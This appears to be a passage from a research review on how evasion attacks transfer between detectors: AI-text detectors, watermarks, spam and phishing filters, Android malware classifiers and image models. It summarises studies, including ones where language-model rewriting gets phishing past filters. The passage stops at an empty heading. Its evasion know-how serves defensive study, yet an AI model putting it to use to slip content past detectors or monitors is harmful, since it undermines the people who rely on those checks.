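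The deliberate alterations had much less uniform effects. One of them lowered the accuracy of five detectors by an average of 40.6 points but that of a sixth by only 0.3, so the text still contained evidence of AI authorship. Another lowered the accuracy of two probability-based detectors by more than 30 points each but raised that of two other detectors by 11.5 and 22.7 points. The researchers suspect that this alteration accidentally made the text more like the training data of one of the detectors that improved. They conclude that attacking a detector would be difficult without knowing its type or training data.

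PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, has since tested detectors against people trying to evade them. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe et al., 2026) describes the 2025 contest, in which some participants altered AI texts and others built detectors without knowing what the alterations would be. The leading detector, a fine-tuned language model, scored 98.9 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. Binoculars scored 86.6. A single overall score can't show how much the alterations lowered each detector's performance, but the leader's result means that most of the evidence remained for a detector trained to use it.

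In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate human writing from three degrees of AI involvement. Texts with low and high AI involvement formed distinct groups in the classifier's internal representation, but these groups overlapped heavily after the texts were rewritten. The classifier had not been trained on rewritten text. Adding rewritten examples to its training data restored some of its accuracy, so at least part of the overlap came from the features the classifier had learned to use rather than from a loss of evidence in the text.

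Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) found in *StealthRL* that text rewritten to evade some detectors also evaded held-out ones, though they "do not claim a universal mechanism for all detector families". This result alone can't show whether the rewriting removed the evidence of AI writing or exploited a quirk that the detectors share.

### When familiar cues reverse

A strong enough shared quirk can make detectors systematically wrong. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven probability-based detectors on imitations of well-known authors. The human texts were excerpts from seven writers, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. To produce the imitations, three language models that had learned each writer's style continued the openings of those excerpts. For comparison, they used a general collection of human and AI text from sources such as Wikipedia and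 Reddit. All seven detectors took their probabilities from the same language model, GPT-J.

| AUROC of detector | General text by ChatGPT | Imitated authors, mildest case | Imitated authors, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Log-rank | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of the two | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Lastde | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
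| Lastde++, a refined version | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

An AUROC of 0.09 is far worse than guessing. It means the detector rates the human excerpt as more machine-like than the imitation about 91% of the time. Reversing its verdicts would give an AUROC of 0.91, which, by the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues, requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.58. The imitations therefore still contain evidence of AI authorship, but the detectors mistake it for evidence of human authorship.

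Gao and colleagues call this the feature-inversion trap and trace it to text diversity. Many detectors assume that human writing is more varied than machine writing. That holds in general, but the imitations could be more varied and less coherent than the originals. To find what had reversed, the researchers represented each text by its activations in GPT-2. They let $v_G$ be the difference between a machine text and a human text in the general collection, and $v_S$ the same difference for the imitations. They then looked for the direction $w$, of length 1, that minimises

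$$\sum (w^\top v_G)(w^\top v_S)$$

A product is negative when the machine text lies on one side of the human text in the general collection and on the other side among the imitations. The difference between machine and human text therefore reverses most strongly along the direction with the most negative total.

Across 45 sets of text, the gap between machine and human writing along this direction was strongly negatively correlated with the AUROC of six detectors (below −0.77 for each). For entropy, which scores text the opposite way, the correlation was about 0.6. The researchers also shuffled words into nonsense and sorted the results along the same direction. The detectors still tended to separate the two ends, but they did little better than guessing when the nonsense was sorted along an unrelated direction. The six detectors therefore got worse on the imitations for largely the same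 reason, which also helps explain why entropy improved.

Trained detectors also failed, but their performance fell to near chance instead of reversing. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the general collection had an AUROC above 0.99 on that collection and 0.53 on the imitated authors. A second trained detector fell from 0.85 to 0.54. The researchers also report that trained detectors can do well on imitations if their training data include some, which also shows that the evidence remained.

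The size of the problem varied widely with the generator, and on imitated blog posts the seven detectors' average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.84. Reversing the verdicts isn't practical, because a detector would first have to know which texts were imitations. Nobody tuned the imitations against a detector, so the study doesn't measure transfer, though it does show a weakness that could let an evasion work across detectors.

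### Cues that belong to a dataset

If detectors that rely on the same cues fail together, training them on different data might help. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on measurements of style from two collections of text, one from PAN's 2025 competition and one from a 2025 workshop at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, to see which cues mattered. The PAN classifier relied mainly on the variety of parts of speech, while the COLING classifier relied mainly on the number of paragraphs and how well the text compressed.

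Neither set of cues reliably indicated AI authorship. The best classifier trained on PAN text had an F1 score of 97.3 on PAN text and 76.6 on COLING text, and another fell from 96.9 to 67.2. Classifiers trained on COLING text scored between 78 and 83 on PAN text, which the researchers suggest may show that more diverse training data helps. The evidence for this is weak, because about 64% of the texts in PAN's validation data are AI-written, so a classifier that flagged every text there would score about 78.

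The researchers also tested the best classifier from each collection on text from three language models released after the collections were complete. The last column below gives the smaller of the two miss rates, which is the upper limit on the joint miss rate.

| Generator | Texts | Missed by PAN classifier | Missed by COLING classifier | Most that both could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
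| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% | 0.4% |

Each classifier covers the other's worst gap, but the test contained no human writing, and the COLING classifier flags most texts. On COLING's own test data, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. Some of the protection it appears to add would disappear at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate. Pudasaini and colleagues got more convincing results by combining four types of classifier trained on the same PAN data. On a third collection, the combination had an average F1 score of 94.6, compared with 64.0 for the classifier that had done best on PAN text. Part of that gain may come from one member that happened to suit the new collection.

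Detectors built on different base models can also make different mistakes, even when their training data is identical. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) compares detectors built on BERT and RoBERTa, with each detector's threshold set once and kept fixed. On ordinary answers to questions, the detectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on human and AI text) was 98.3% and 99.5%. On a set that included paraphrases, summaries and translations, it fell to 86.0% and 86.6%. The drops could be similar because rewriting removed evidence that both detectors needed, or because both had learned their cues from the same examples.

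The two detectors' results diverged on text from new sources. The BERT detector missed half of the AI-written peer reviews, while the RoBERTa detector missed 21%. On Reddit posts, the RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 46% of the human writing, compared with 1% for the BERT detector. Thresholds that no longer suited the text could explain much of this difference, but not all of it, because the RoBERTa detector made fewer mistakes of both kinds on scientific abstracts. A detector that added measurements of style to a newer base model did best overall, with a balanced accuracy of 85.9% on the new sources.

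Developers have begun to choose cues that remain usable when the source of the text changes. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a report by one team in this year's competition, describes generator-specific cues that separated the training texts very well but never appeared in text from new domains. The team instead built its detector from cues such as measures of vocabulary and compression, because these still gave a value for every text. Such cues can also mislead a detector, however, and in the study by Pudasaini's team, compression was one of the two that contributed most to the COLING classifier's mistakes. If every developer keeps only the cues that work everywhere, their detectors will depend on the same short list, and an evasion that alters those cues may carry over more easily.

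### Evidence from outside the style

Some detectors avoid the problem by looking for a watermark instead of an AI style. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the generator adds as it writes. In a common design, the previous word and a secret key divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the generator chooses green words more often than it otherwise would. The detector uses the key to count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked passage of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations too high, even if the passage read exactly like human prose.

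The total variation bound still applies to watermarked text, but it no longer gives reason for pessimism about detection. As Sadasivan's team point out, watermarked text can remain far from human text because the generator deliberately adds a difference. A better writing model doesn't erase that difference. A style detector and a watermark detector should therefore be less likely to miss the same passages than two style detectors.

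Another approach is to keep a record of what a language model has produced and search it for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked. Part of the evidence is then in the database, which rewriting the text doesn't change. This works only for text from a provider that keeps such records, just as watermarking works only for text from a generator that adds watermarks. Storing users' conversations also raises privacy concerns.

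Sadasivan and colleagues found that sufficiently heavy rewriting reduced detection by both approaches. A watermark weakens as its marked words disappear, and a match with the record becomes less certain as the text moves further from the original. In 2026, PAN added a watermarking contest to measure how well watermarks survive changes to the text. As Bevendorff and colleagues describe it, participants mark an existing text, the organisers alter it in ways the participants don't know about, and the participants' software then has to find the mark.

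## Similar weights in spam filters and Android malware classifiers

AI-text detectors that rely on the same cues tend to fail on the same texts, but the cues a detector uses are often hard to identify. A simple spam filter is easier to study because it stores one number, a weight, for each word. Researchers can use two filters' weights to calculate how much a change aimed at one will lower the other's score.

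### How a spam filter adds up words

A naive Bayes filter is a Bayesian spam filter that treats each word as independent evidence, which means it can simply add the words' contributions together:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Each term in the sum is a word's weight. Positive weights count towards spam and negative ones towards legitimate mail. Suppose two companies each train a filter on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. The counts are invented, and the logarithms are to base 2.

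| Word | Company A: spam / legitimate messages with the word | Weight in A | Company B: spam / legitimate messages with the word | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 160 / 10 | +4 | 120 / 15 | +3 |
| account | 80 / 40 | +1 | 60 / 60 | 0 |
| meeting | 10 / 80 | −3 | 10 / 160 | −4 |

A message with all three words scores 2 on A and −1 on B, so with a threshold of 0 only A flags it. The two sets of weights are still similar, because spam and office email are each much the same at both companies. Most changes that lower a message's score on A will therefore lower its score on B too.

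Different algorithms can produce similar weights. Logistic regression also adds up one weight per word, but it fits all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. Linear support vector machines add up weights too, and detectors that do this are called linear.

### The same words on two filters

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek compared a naive Bayes filter with a form of logistic regression. They trained both on the same 500,000 messages, which Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They measured how each filter's scores changed when spam also contained words typical of legitimate mail.

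They compiled some of their word lists from public text, without access to either filter. In one group of four, every list lowered both filters' scores, but the lists' order of effectiveness against one filter was the reverse of their order against the other. With one list, getting typical spam past logistic regression took more than six times as many words as getting it past naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek rescaled the word weights in both spam filters so that adding words with a total weight of −1 would get the median blocked spam message through. The average negative weight was almost the same in both (−0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for logistic regression), but the most negative was −0.13 for naive Bayes and −0.63 for logistic regression, which relied much more heavily on a few features. A word can therefore count as a sign of legitimate mail in both filters but carry much more weight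 in one of them.

The protection that Paul Graham expected from differences between recipients was missing here, since Lowd and Meek trained each filter on everyone's mail together.

They also tuned word lists directly on each filter, which cut the spam it blocked by 63% to almost 100%. After they retrained the filters on data that included altered messages, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack, so the altered spam still contained enough evidence to identify it. However, they tested the retrained filters on the same word lists used in retraining, and a new list might require retraining again.

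Lowd and Meek didn't report whether a list tuned on one filter worked on the other. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) describe an experiment that came closer to testing transfer. Spam altered to get past a naive Bayes filter also disrupted logistic regression, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine.

### Rewritten phishing mail

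Language models can now reword a whole email while keeping its request. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested 600 phishing emails and rewritten versions of them on three established filters and three classifiers they had trained themselves. The percentages below are shares of the 600.

| Filter | Originals missed | Rewritten emails missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
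| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 135 (22.5%) |
| Naive Bayes | 33 (5.5%) | 182 (30.3%) |
| Support vector machine | 45 (7.5%) | 179 (29.8%) |
| Logistic regression | 31 (5.2%) | 140 (23.3%) |

The rewriting was meant to get past phishing filters in general, and Afane and colleagues don't describe tuning it on any of the six. The table therefore shows a weakness that the filters share, but it isn't a strict test of transfer. Detectors that don't add up word weights also missed more of the rewritten emails. On a second set of 400 fraud emails, five language models acting as judges missed between 1 and 16 of the originals and between 33 and 89 of the rewritten versions. Those were 2024 models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

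Afane and colleagues don't report how often the filters missed the same emails, so their published counts can't show whether the filters' misses were independent. About 19 of the 600 rewritten emails would get past both Gmail and Proofpoint if the two missed emails independently, but 95 would if Gmail missed every email that Proofpoint missed.

Adding rewritten emails to the training data helped here too. The retrained support vector machine caught 94.4% of the rewritten phishing in a separate test, about 13 percentage points more than before. That test contained only phishing, so it did not measure false alarms, which may also have increased.

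*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, found less uniform results. It tested ten phishing detectors on public collections of human-written and AI-written messages, scoring each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and around 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on the AI-written collections. SecureNet, the best on human writing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, while Email Agent, a weak detector, improved from 0.22 to 0.27. Chen and colleagues caution that the collections also differ in ways other than authorship, so AI authorship may not explain the whole drop.

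They also used 21 measures of persuasive language to look for cues that might have stopped working. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate messages on all 21. In AI-written mail, phishing scored higher on only two, legitimate messages scored higher on twelve, and the other seven showed no significant difference. AI-written phishing was more persuasive than human-written phishing, but the increase was often larger for legitimate mail. Persuasive language is therefore less useful to a filter as a sign of phishing.

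Phishing with a high value on one of these measures was more likely to get past SecureNet but less likely to get past two other detectors. Results also depended on which language model wrote the mail. Across six models that generated messages by the same process, SecureNet's score ranged from 0.19 to 0.64, and that of PhishingV3, the best industrial detector, from 0.05 to 0.50. Both scored below 0.2 on one model's messages. On another's, SecureNet scored 0.19 but PhishingV3 scored 0.50, so PhishingV3 could have caught some of the messages SecureNet missed.

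### The angle between two detectors

For linear detectors, geometry gives an exact answer to how far a change carries over. Let $x$ be the list of an input's features and $w_A$ the list of detector A's weights. A's score is $w_A \cdot x$ plus a constant. An evader who can change the input by a total length of $\varepsilon$ lowers this score most by moving directly against the weights:

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{w_A}{\|w_A\|}$$

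The same change alters detector B's score by

$$w_B \cdot \delta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\|w_A\|} = -\varepsilon\,\|w_B\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists of weights. A change of the same length aimed at B would lower its score by $\varepsilon\|w_B\|$. At a cosine of 0.6, B's score therefore falls 60% as far as it would under a change aimed at B. The two company filters, with weights (4, 1, −3) and (3, 0, −4), have a cosine of 0.94.

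The cosine isn't the share of inputs that get through, because that also depends on how far above the threshold they started. Suppose B's weights have length 5, and the bad inputs it catches are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points above its threshold. B would then miss these shares of them:

| Length of change | Aimed at B | Aimed at A, cosine 0.6 | Aimed at A, cosine 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 1.5% |
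| 2 | 100% | 60% | 3% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 6% |

A large enough change aimed at detector A can also get everything past detector B. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits, where enlarging the changes made them carry over far more often.

Two unrelated detectors with 1,000 features typically have a cosine of about 0.03. If one detector's direction is the first axis and the other's direction has length 1, the squares of the second direction's 1,000 coordinates add up to 1 and, since no axis is special, average 1/1,000 each. The cosine is the first coordinate, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. With the roughly 290,000 features in Lowd and Meek's filters, it would be about 0.002. Chance alone would essentially never produce a cosine of 0.6, so if modest changes carry over well between two linear detectors, the detectors almost certainly have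 something in common.

Two spam filters may not need much in common for their weights to align. Suppose they agree on whether each word suggests spam or legitimate mail, but the sizes of their weights are unrelated. If each filter's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the cosine between the two weight vectors is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. If the filters agree on only 80% of the words, the cosine is still about 0.38. Two filters can therefore align just because both are mostly right about what spam looks like. An organisation can't remove that kind of similarity without making one of the filters worse.

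Detectors with similar weights also tend to make the same ordinary misses. If an input's features vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between two linear detectors' scores equals the cosine between their weights. Real features aren't independent, though. If one filter uses only the words in a message and another uses only the sender's details, the cosine is zero, and changing the words to evade the first doesn't affect the second's score. But if spammers who write convincingly also tend to disguise the sender well, the two filters will still miss many of the same messages. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't imply a low joint miss rate.

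### When the weights change from input to input

Many detectors aren't linear, so the effect of one feature depends on the others, but shared directions can still exist. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2019) develops a theory of these directions for linear classifiers and simple two-layer neural networks.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extend the cosine argument by treating each detector as approximately linear near a given input. They work with the detector's loss, a number that rises as its verdict gets worse. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla\ell$, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature, so it does the job that the weights do in a linear detector. The model the evader tunes on is called the surrogate, and its loss is $\hat\ell$.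 A change of length $\varepsilon$ aimed at the surrogate raises the target's loss by about

$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\; \underbrace{\|\nabla\ell\|}_{S}\; \underbrace{\frac{\nabla\hat\ell\cdot\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|\,\|\nabla\ell\|}}_{R}$$

The first factor, $S$, is the target's sensitivity to input changes and doesn't depend on the surrogate. The second, $R$, is the cosine between the two models' gradients, which measures how well the models align.

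Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. They define it as the variance of that loss at a given input when the surrogate is trained repeatedly on different samples of the same kind of data:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2$$

If $V$ is large, a change that works on the surrogate may depend on accidents of one training sample, and it is less likely to work on another model. When a change fails to carry over in a test, the cause may be an erratic surrogate, in which case the test is weak evidence of the target's robustness.

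### Android malware

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. DREBIN describes each app by yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission. The researchers kept the 5,000 most informative features and set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.5% of legitimate apps. They then altered 1,000 malicious apps, only adding features to avoid breaking the apps.

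To study sensitivity, they trained two versions of each type of classifier, one with weak regularisation, which does little to discourage large weights, and one with strong regularisation. With five additions tuned directly on the target, the weakly regularised linear support vector machine missed 98% of the malware and the strongly regularised one missed 27%. For neural networks, the figures were 57% and 35%. With 30 additions, however, all four of these classifiers missed at least 95%. Strong regularisation also raised the neural network's miss rate on unaltered malware from 5% to 11%. Lowd and Meek had seen a similar effect with spam. When they discouraged large weights in logistic regression, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words.

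The next table shows the results of tuning 30 additions on one type of classifier and testing them on another. It covers the weakly regularised versions of logistic regression, ridge regression (also a linear method) and a neural network.

| Tuned on | Tested on | Alignment $R$ | Unaltered malware missed | Altered malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Neural network | 0.42 | 5% | 82% |
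| Neural network | Logistic regression | 0.38 | 7% | 98% |
| Logistic regression | Ridge | 0.16 | 8% | 61% |
| Ridge | Neural network | 0.11 | 5% | 9% |
| Ridge | Logistic regression | 0.09 | 7% | 40% |
| Neural network | Ridge | 0.05 | 8% | 25% |

Evasion transferred most in the two best-aligned pairs. The lowest alignment in the table, 0.05, is more than three times the typical value for random directions in 5,000 dimensions, and it still came with a clear rise in misses. Alignment doesn't fully explain transfer, however. Additions tuned on ridge regression raised logistic regression's miss rate from 7% to 40% but barely affected the neural network, which was slightly better aligned with ridge regression.

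Demontis and colleagues also compared all the pairs of surrogate and target for which they could calculate gradients. For each pair, they divided the target's error rate on additions tuned on the surrogate by its error rate on additions tuned on the target itself. With five additions, this ratio had a correlation of 0.69 with alignment, so alignment accounts for about half of the ratio's variation between pairs.

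### Where the linear approximation fails

The linear approximation works best for small changes. Suppose a detector's score is the product of two features, so each affects the score more when the other is high. An input with values 3 and 1 scores 3. If an evader lowers the values by 2 and 1, the approximation gives a drop of 5, but the score drops by only 3. For changes a quarter of that size, the estimated drop is 1.25 and the actual drop is 1.125. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can also hold for larger changes if the detector is close to linear, as strongly regularised ones often are.

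In security data there may be no such thing as a small change. For example, an app either requests a permission or doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues note that if a program's call to the operating system to write a file is replaced with a call to read one, it isn't clear whether the change is small or large.

The cosine can also be misleading when the evader can make only certain changes. Take two linear detectors with weights (5, 5, −3, −1) and (5, 5, −1, −3), whose cosine is 0.93. Suppose the first two features are already present and the evader can only add one feature. An evader who tunes on the first detector adds the third feature, which lowers that detector's score by 3 but the other's by only 1. Adding the fourth feature would have lowered the second detector's score by 3, so the evader's choice is a third as effective against that detector as the best choice, not 93% as effective.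 The formula for $R$ has the same limitation, because it is exact, under the linear approximation, when the evader can change every feature a little, whereas the DREBIN evaders made a few whole additions. This may also be why Lowd and Meek's filters ranked the same word lists so differently.

Random forests don't fit the approximation. Their scores move in steps as individual trees change their votes, so they have no useful gradient. On DREBIN, changes tuned on other classifiers had little effect on them. They missed between 2% and 15% of the malware with 30 additions, compared with 5% of unaltered malware. But when Demontis and colleagues trained random forests to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, small changes tuned on other classifiers raised the error rate from 2% to between 43% and 54%.

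The researchers attributed the difference to how the evader changed the input. In the digit test, the evader could adjust almost every pixel slightly, and many trees split on values so close to black or white that a tiny adjustment could flip their output. One tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, adding a few features to an app leaves most trees unaffected, so the majority vote usually stays the same.

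## Fragile cues that models learn from the same data

The same changes tend to fool detectors with similar weights, but that doesn't explain why separately built detectors, some with quite different algorithms, would resemble each other. One explanation is that they learn the same fragile patterns from their training data. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers can control what a network learns from and can easily see that an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

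### Why separate models pick up the same cues

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, argues that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Some of these patterns are non-robust features, which a small change to the input can reverse. Because the patterns are in the data, two models trained on different samples of the same kind of data will probably both use them. A change that reverses such a pattern will then mislead both models, even if their designs differ.

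To make this precise, let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a feature $f$ turn each input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In this invented example, a network tells cats from dogs by adding up two features.

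| Feature | Average agreement with the label | Most that a small change can subtract | Agreement after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Faint texture | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Sum of both | 1.4 | 2.1 | −0.7 |

If the two features err independently, their sum is slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than ear shape alone, so training favours using both. A network that used only ear shape would still have classified the photograph correctly after the change.

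### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether such patterns exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on photographs whose labels all looked wrong. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph very slightly so that an ordinary network misread it as another class, then relabelled it as that class. A person would see a normal picture of a cat labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

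With false classes chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same false label. A network that learned only from what a person could see in those pictures would have got nearly every test photograph wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the false class, and the network had learned to recognise them.

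The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the harder set of mislabelled pictures, which they had made using a network called ResNet-50. The better a design did on normal test photographs after this training, the more often images altered to fool ResNet-50 also fooled normally trained networks of that design. This is what we would expect if transfer depends on how readily a design learns ResNet-50's fragile cues. However, five designs are a small sample, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 in other ways might score high on both measures.

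If the fragile cues are in the data, removing them should also make a network harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training photographs so that they mainly contained features used by a network that was already hard to fool. Crawford's team also repeated this and compared it with adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images with their correct labels. The table gives the share of photographs that each network got right.

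| Training | Unaltered | Small change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Photographs rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Photographs rebuilt from a robust network's features | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Different data alone raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% under small changes, so the data matters. But the benefit vanished under larger changes, where adversarial training worked much better. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt photographs still contained non-robust features and that the new network had gone back to using them.

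### How much two models share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated in how many independent directions an image can be changed to fool a model, and how many of those directions also work on a second model. They counted directions as independent if they were at right angles to each other. For handwritten digits and a simple neural network, they found an average of 44 such directions per image, of which about 25 also fooled a deeper network. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

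The figure of 25 isn't a fixed property of digits or of neural networks. For two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, the averages were 15 directions and only about 2 that transferred. The count also depends on how large a change the researchers permit. Suppose that a direction must have at least a share $\alpha$ of the effect of the most effective direction. For directions at right angles, the squares of these shares can't add up to more than 1, so the largest possible number is

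$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor$$

as long as the input has that many dimensions. If the permitted change is twice the smallest one that works, $\alpha$ is 1/2 and there are at most 4 directions. If it is five times the smallest, there can be 25. This assumes that the model is roughly linear near the input, the same approximation that lies behind the angle between two detectors' gradients.

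Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image has to move before a model classifies it differently. In one comparison, the first network's classification changed at an average distance of 1.64, and the second's changed within about 0.32 of the same point. The permitted change was 5, so an alteration that went well past the point where the first network's classification changed would usually change the second's too. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap between the two points only to 0.63, too little to stop transfer.

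Some changes fool several models even though nobody tuned them on any model. For telling 3s from 7s, Tramèr's team shifted each digit along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, that of a neural network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. This isn't transfer, because there was no source model, but it supports the idea that the data can create a weakness that different designs share. The researchers found that every linear or quadratic model that didn't use the difference in averages had low accuracy on this task. (A quadratic model can use products of pixels as well as single pixels.)

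They also built a case in which transfer fails. Linear and quadratic models of 3s and 7s normally shared more than 60% of their altered images. They then added a mark to two central pixels, which had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3.

| First pixel | Second pixel | Product | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 7 |
| − | − | + | 7 |
| + | − | − | 3 |
| − | + | − | 3 |

Neither pixel alone predicted the digit, so the linear model ignored the mark. The quadratic model could use the product of the two pixels, which predicted the digit perfectly. Both models were still easy to fool, but the change that fooled one didn't work on the other. Transfer is therefore not inevitable, even between two vulnerable models trained on the same data. The pair still wasn't safe, because combining the two changes fooled both models at once.

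### When the flaw belongs to one model

Some altered images exploit an accident of one network's training rather than a pattern in the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced such images deliberately by searching for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others of the same design. He then tested them on a newly trained network and repeated the harder mislabelling experiment with them. He did all this twice, once limiting the change to each pixel and once limiting the total change.

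| Altered images | Fooled the targeted network | Fooled a new network | Accuracy of a network trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Chosen not to transfer, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, limit on total | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Chosen not to transfer, limit on total | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

We might expect images chosen because they did not fool ten networks not to fool an eleventh, so the last column is more informative. A network trained on the non-transferring images learned almost nothing that helped with normal photographs. Those alterations therefore contained few patterns from the data.

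Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contains no fragile cue. The task was to distinguish all-white images from all-black ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the examples deliberately mislabelled. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, but a large network trained until it had memorised the mislabelled examples failed after a change of 0.01.

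In their reply, Ilyas and his co-authors agreed that such flaws exist, but said they had never claimed that non-robust features were the only cause. They also argued that the result strengthens the link between features and transfer, because the images that didn't transfer were the same ones from which a new network learned nothing. This seems right. The two sides still disagree about the definition. Nakkiran objects that, for any robust feature, someone can invent a non-robust one that matches it on all natural data, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. The training experiments are better evidence than the definition, because an invented feature of that kind wouldn't help a new network classify ordinary photographs.

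Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by running each original image and its altered version through four more networks, which differed from the targeted one only in their random starting point. They measured how far the four networks' average output moved, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 is the typical difference between ordinary photographs of the two classes. Alterations that scored below 0.1 mostly reflected flaws of the targeted network. The last column repeats the test on a network trained by a method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

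| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 | Targeted network's accuracy | Successful alterations scoring below 0.1 | The same, with the other training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The smallest changes mostly exploited one network's flaws, while larger ones nearly always affected the other networks too. This may partly explain why Szegedy and colleagues' changes to handwritten digits carried over much better once they enlarged them.

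The score is somewhat circular, because it counts an alteration as using the data's features if it affects other networks, which is close to the definition of transfer. Crawford's team therefore ran a second check, applying random crops, rotations and colour shifts of the kind used in training. Standard altered images kept their false label 95.1% of the time, but non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the correct label. The team cautions that the two kinds of alteration probably lie on a continuum.

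The other training method removed many of the network-specific flaws, but manipulating the shared features still took just as large a change. A developer could therefore make a detector harder to evade on its own without making it less likely to miss what other detectors miss.

### When models learn in different ways

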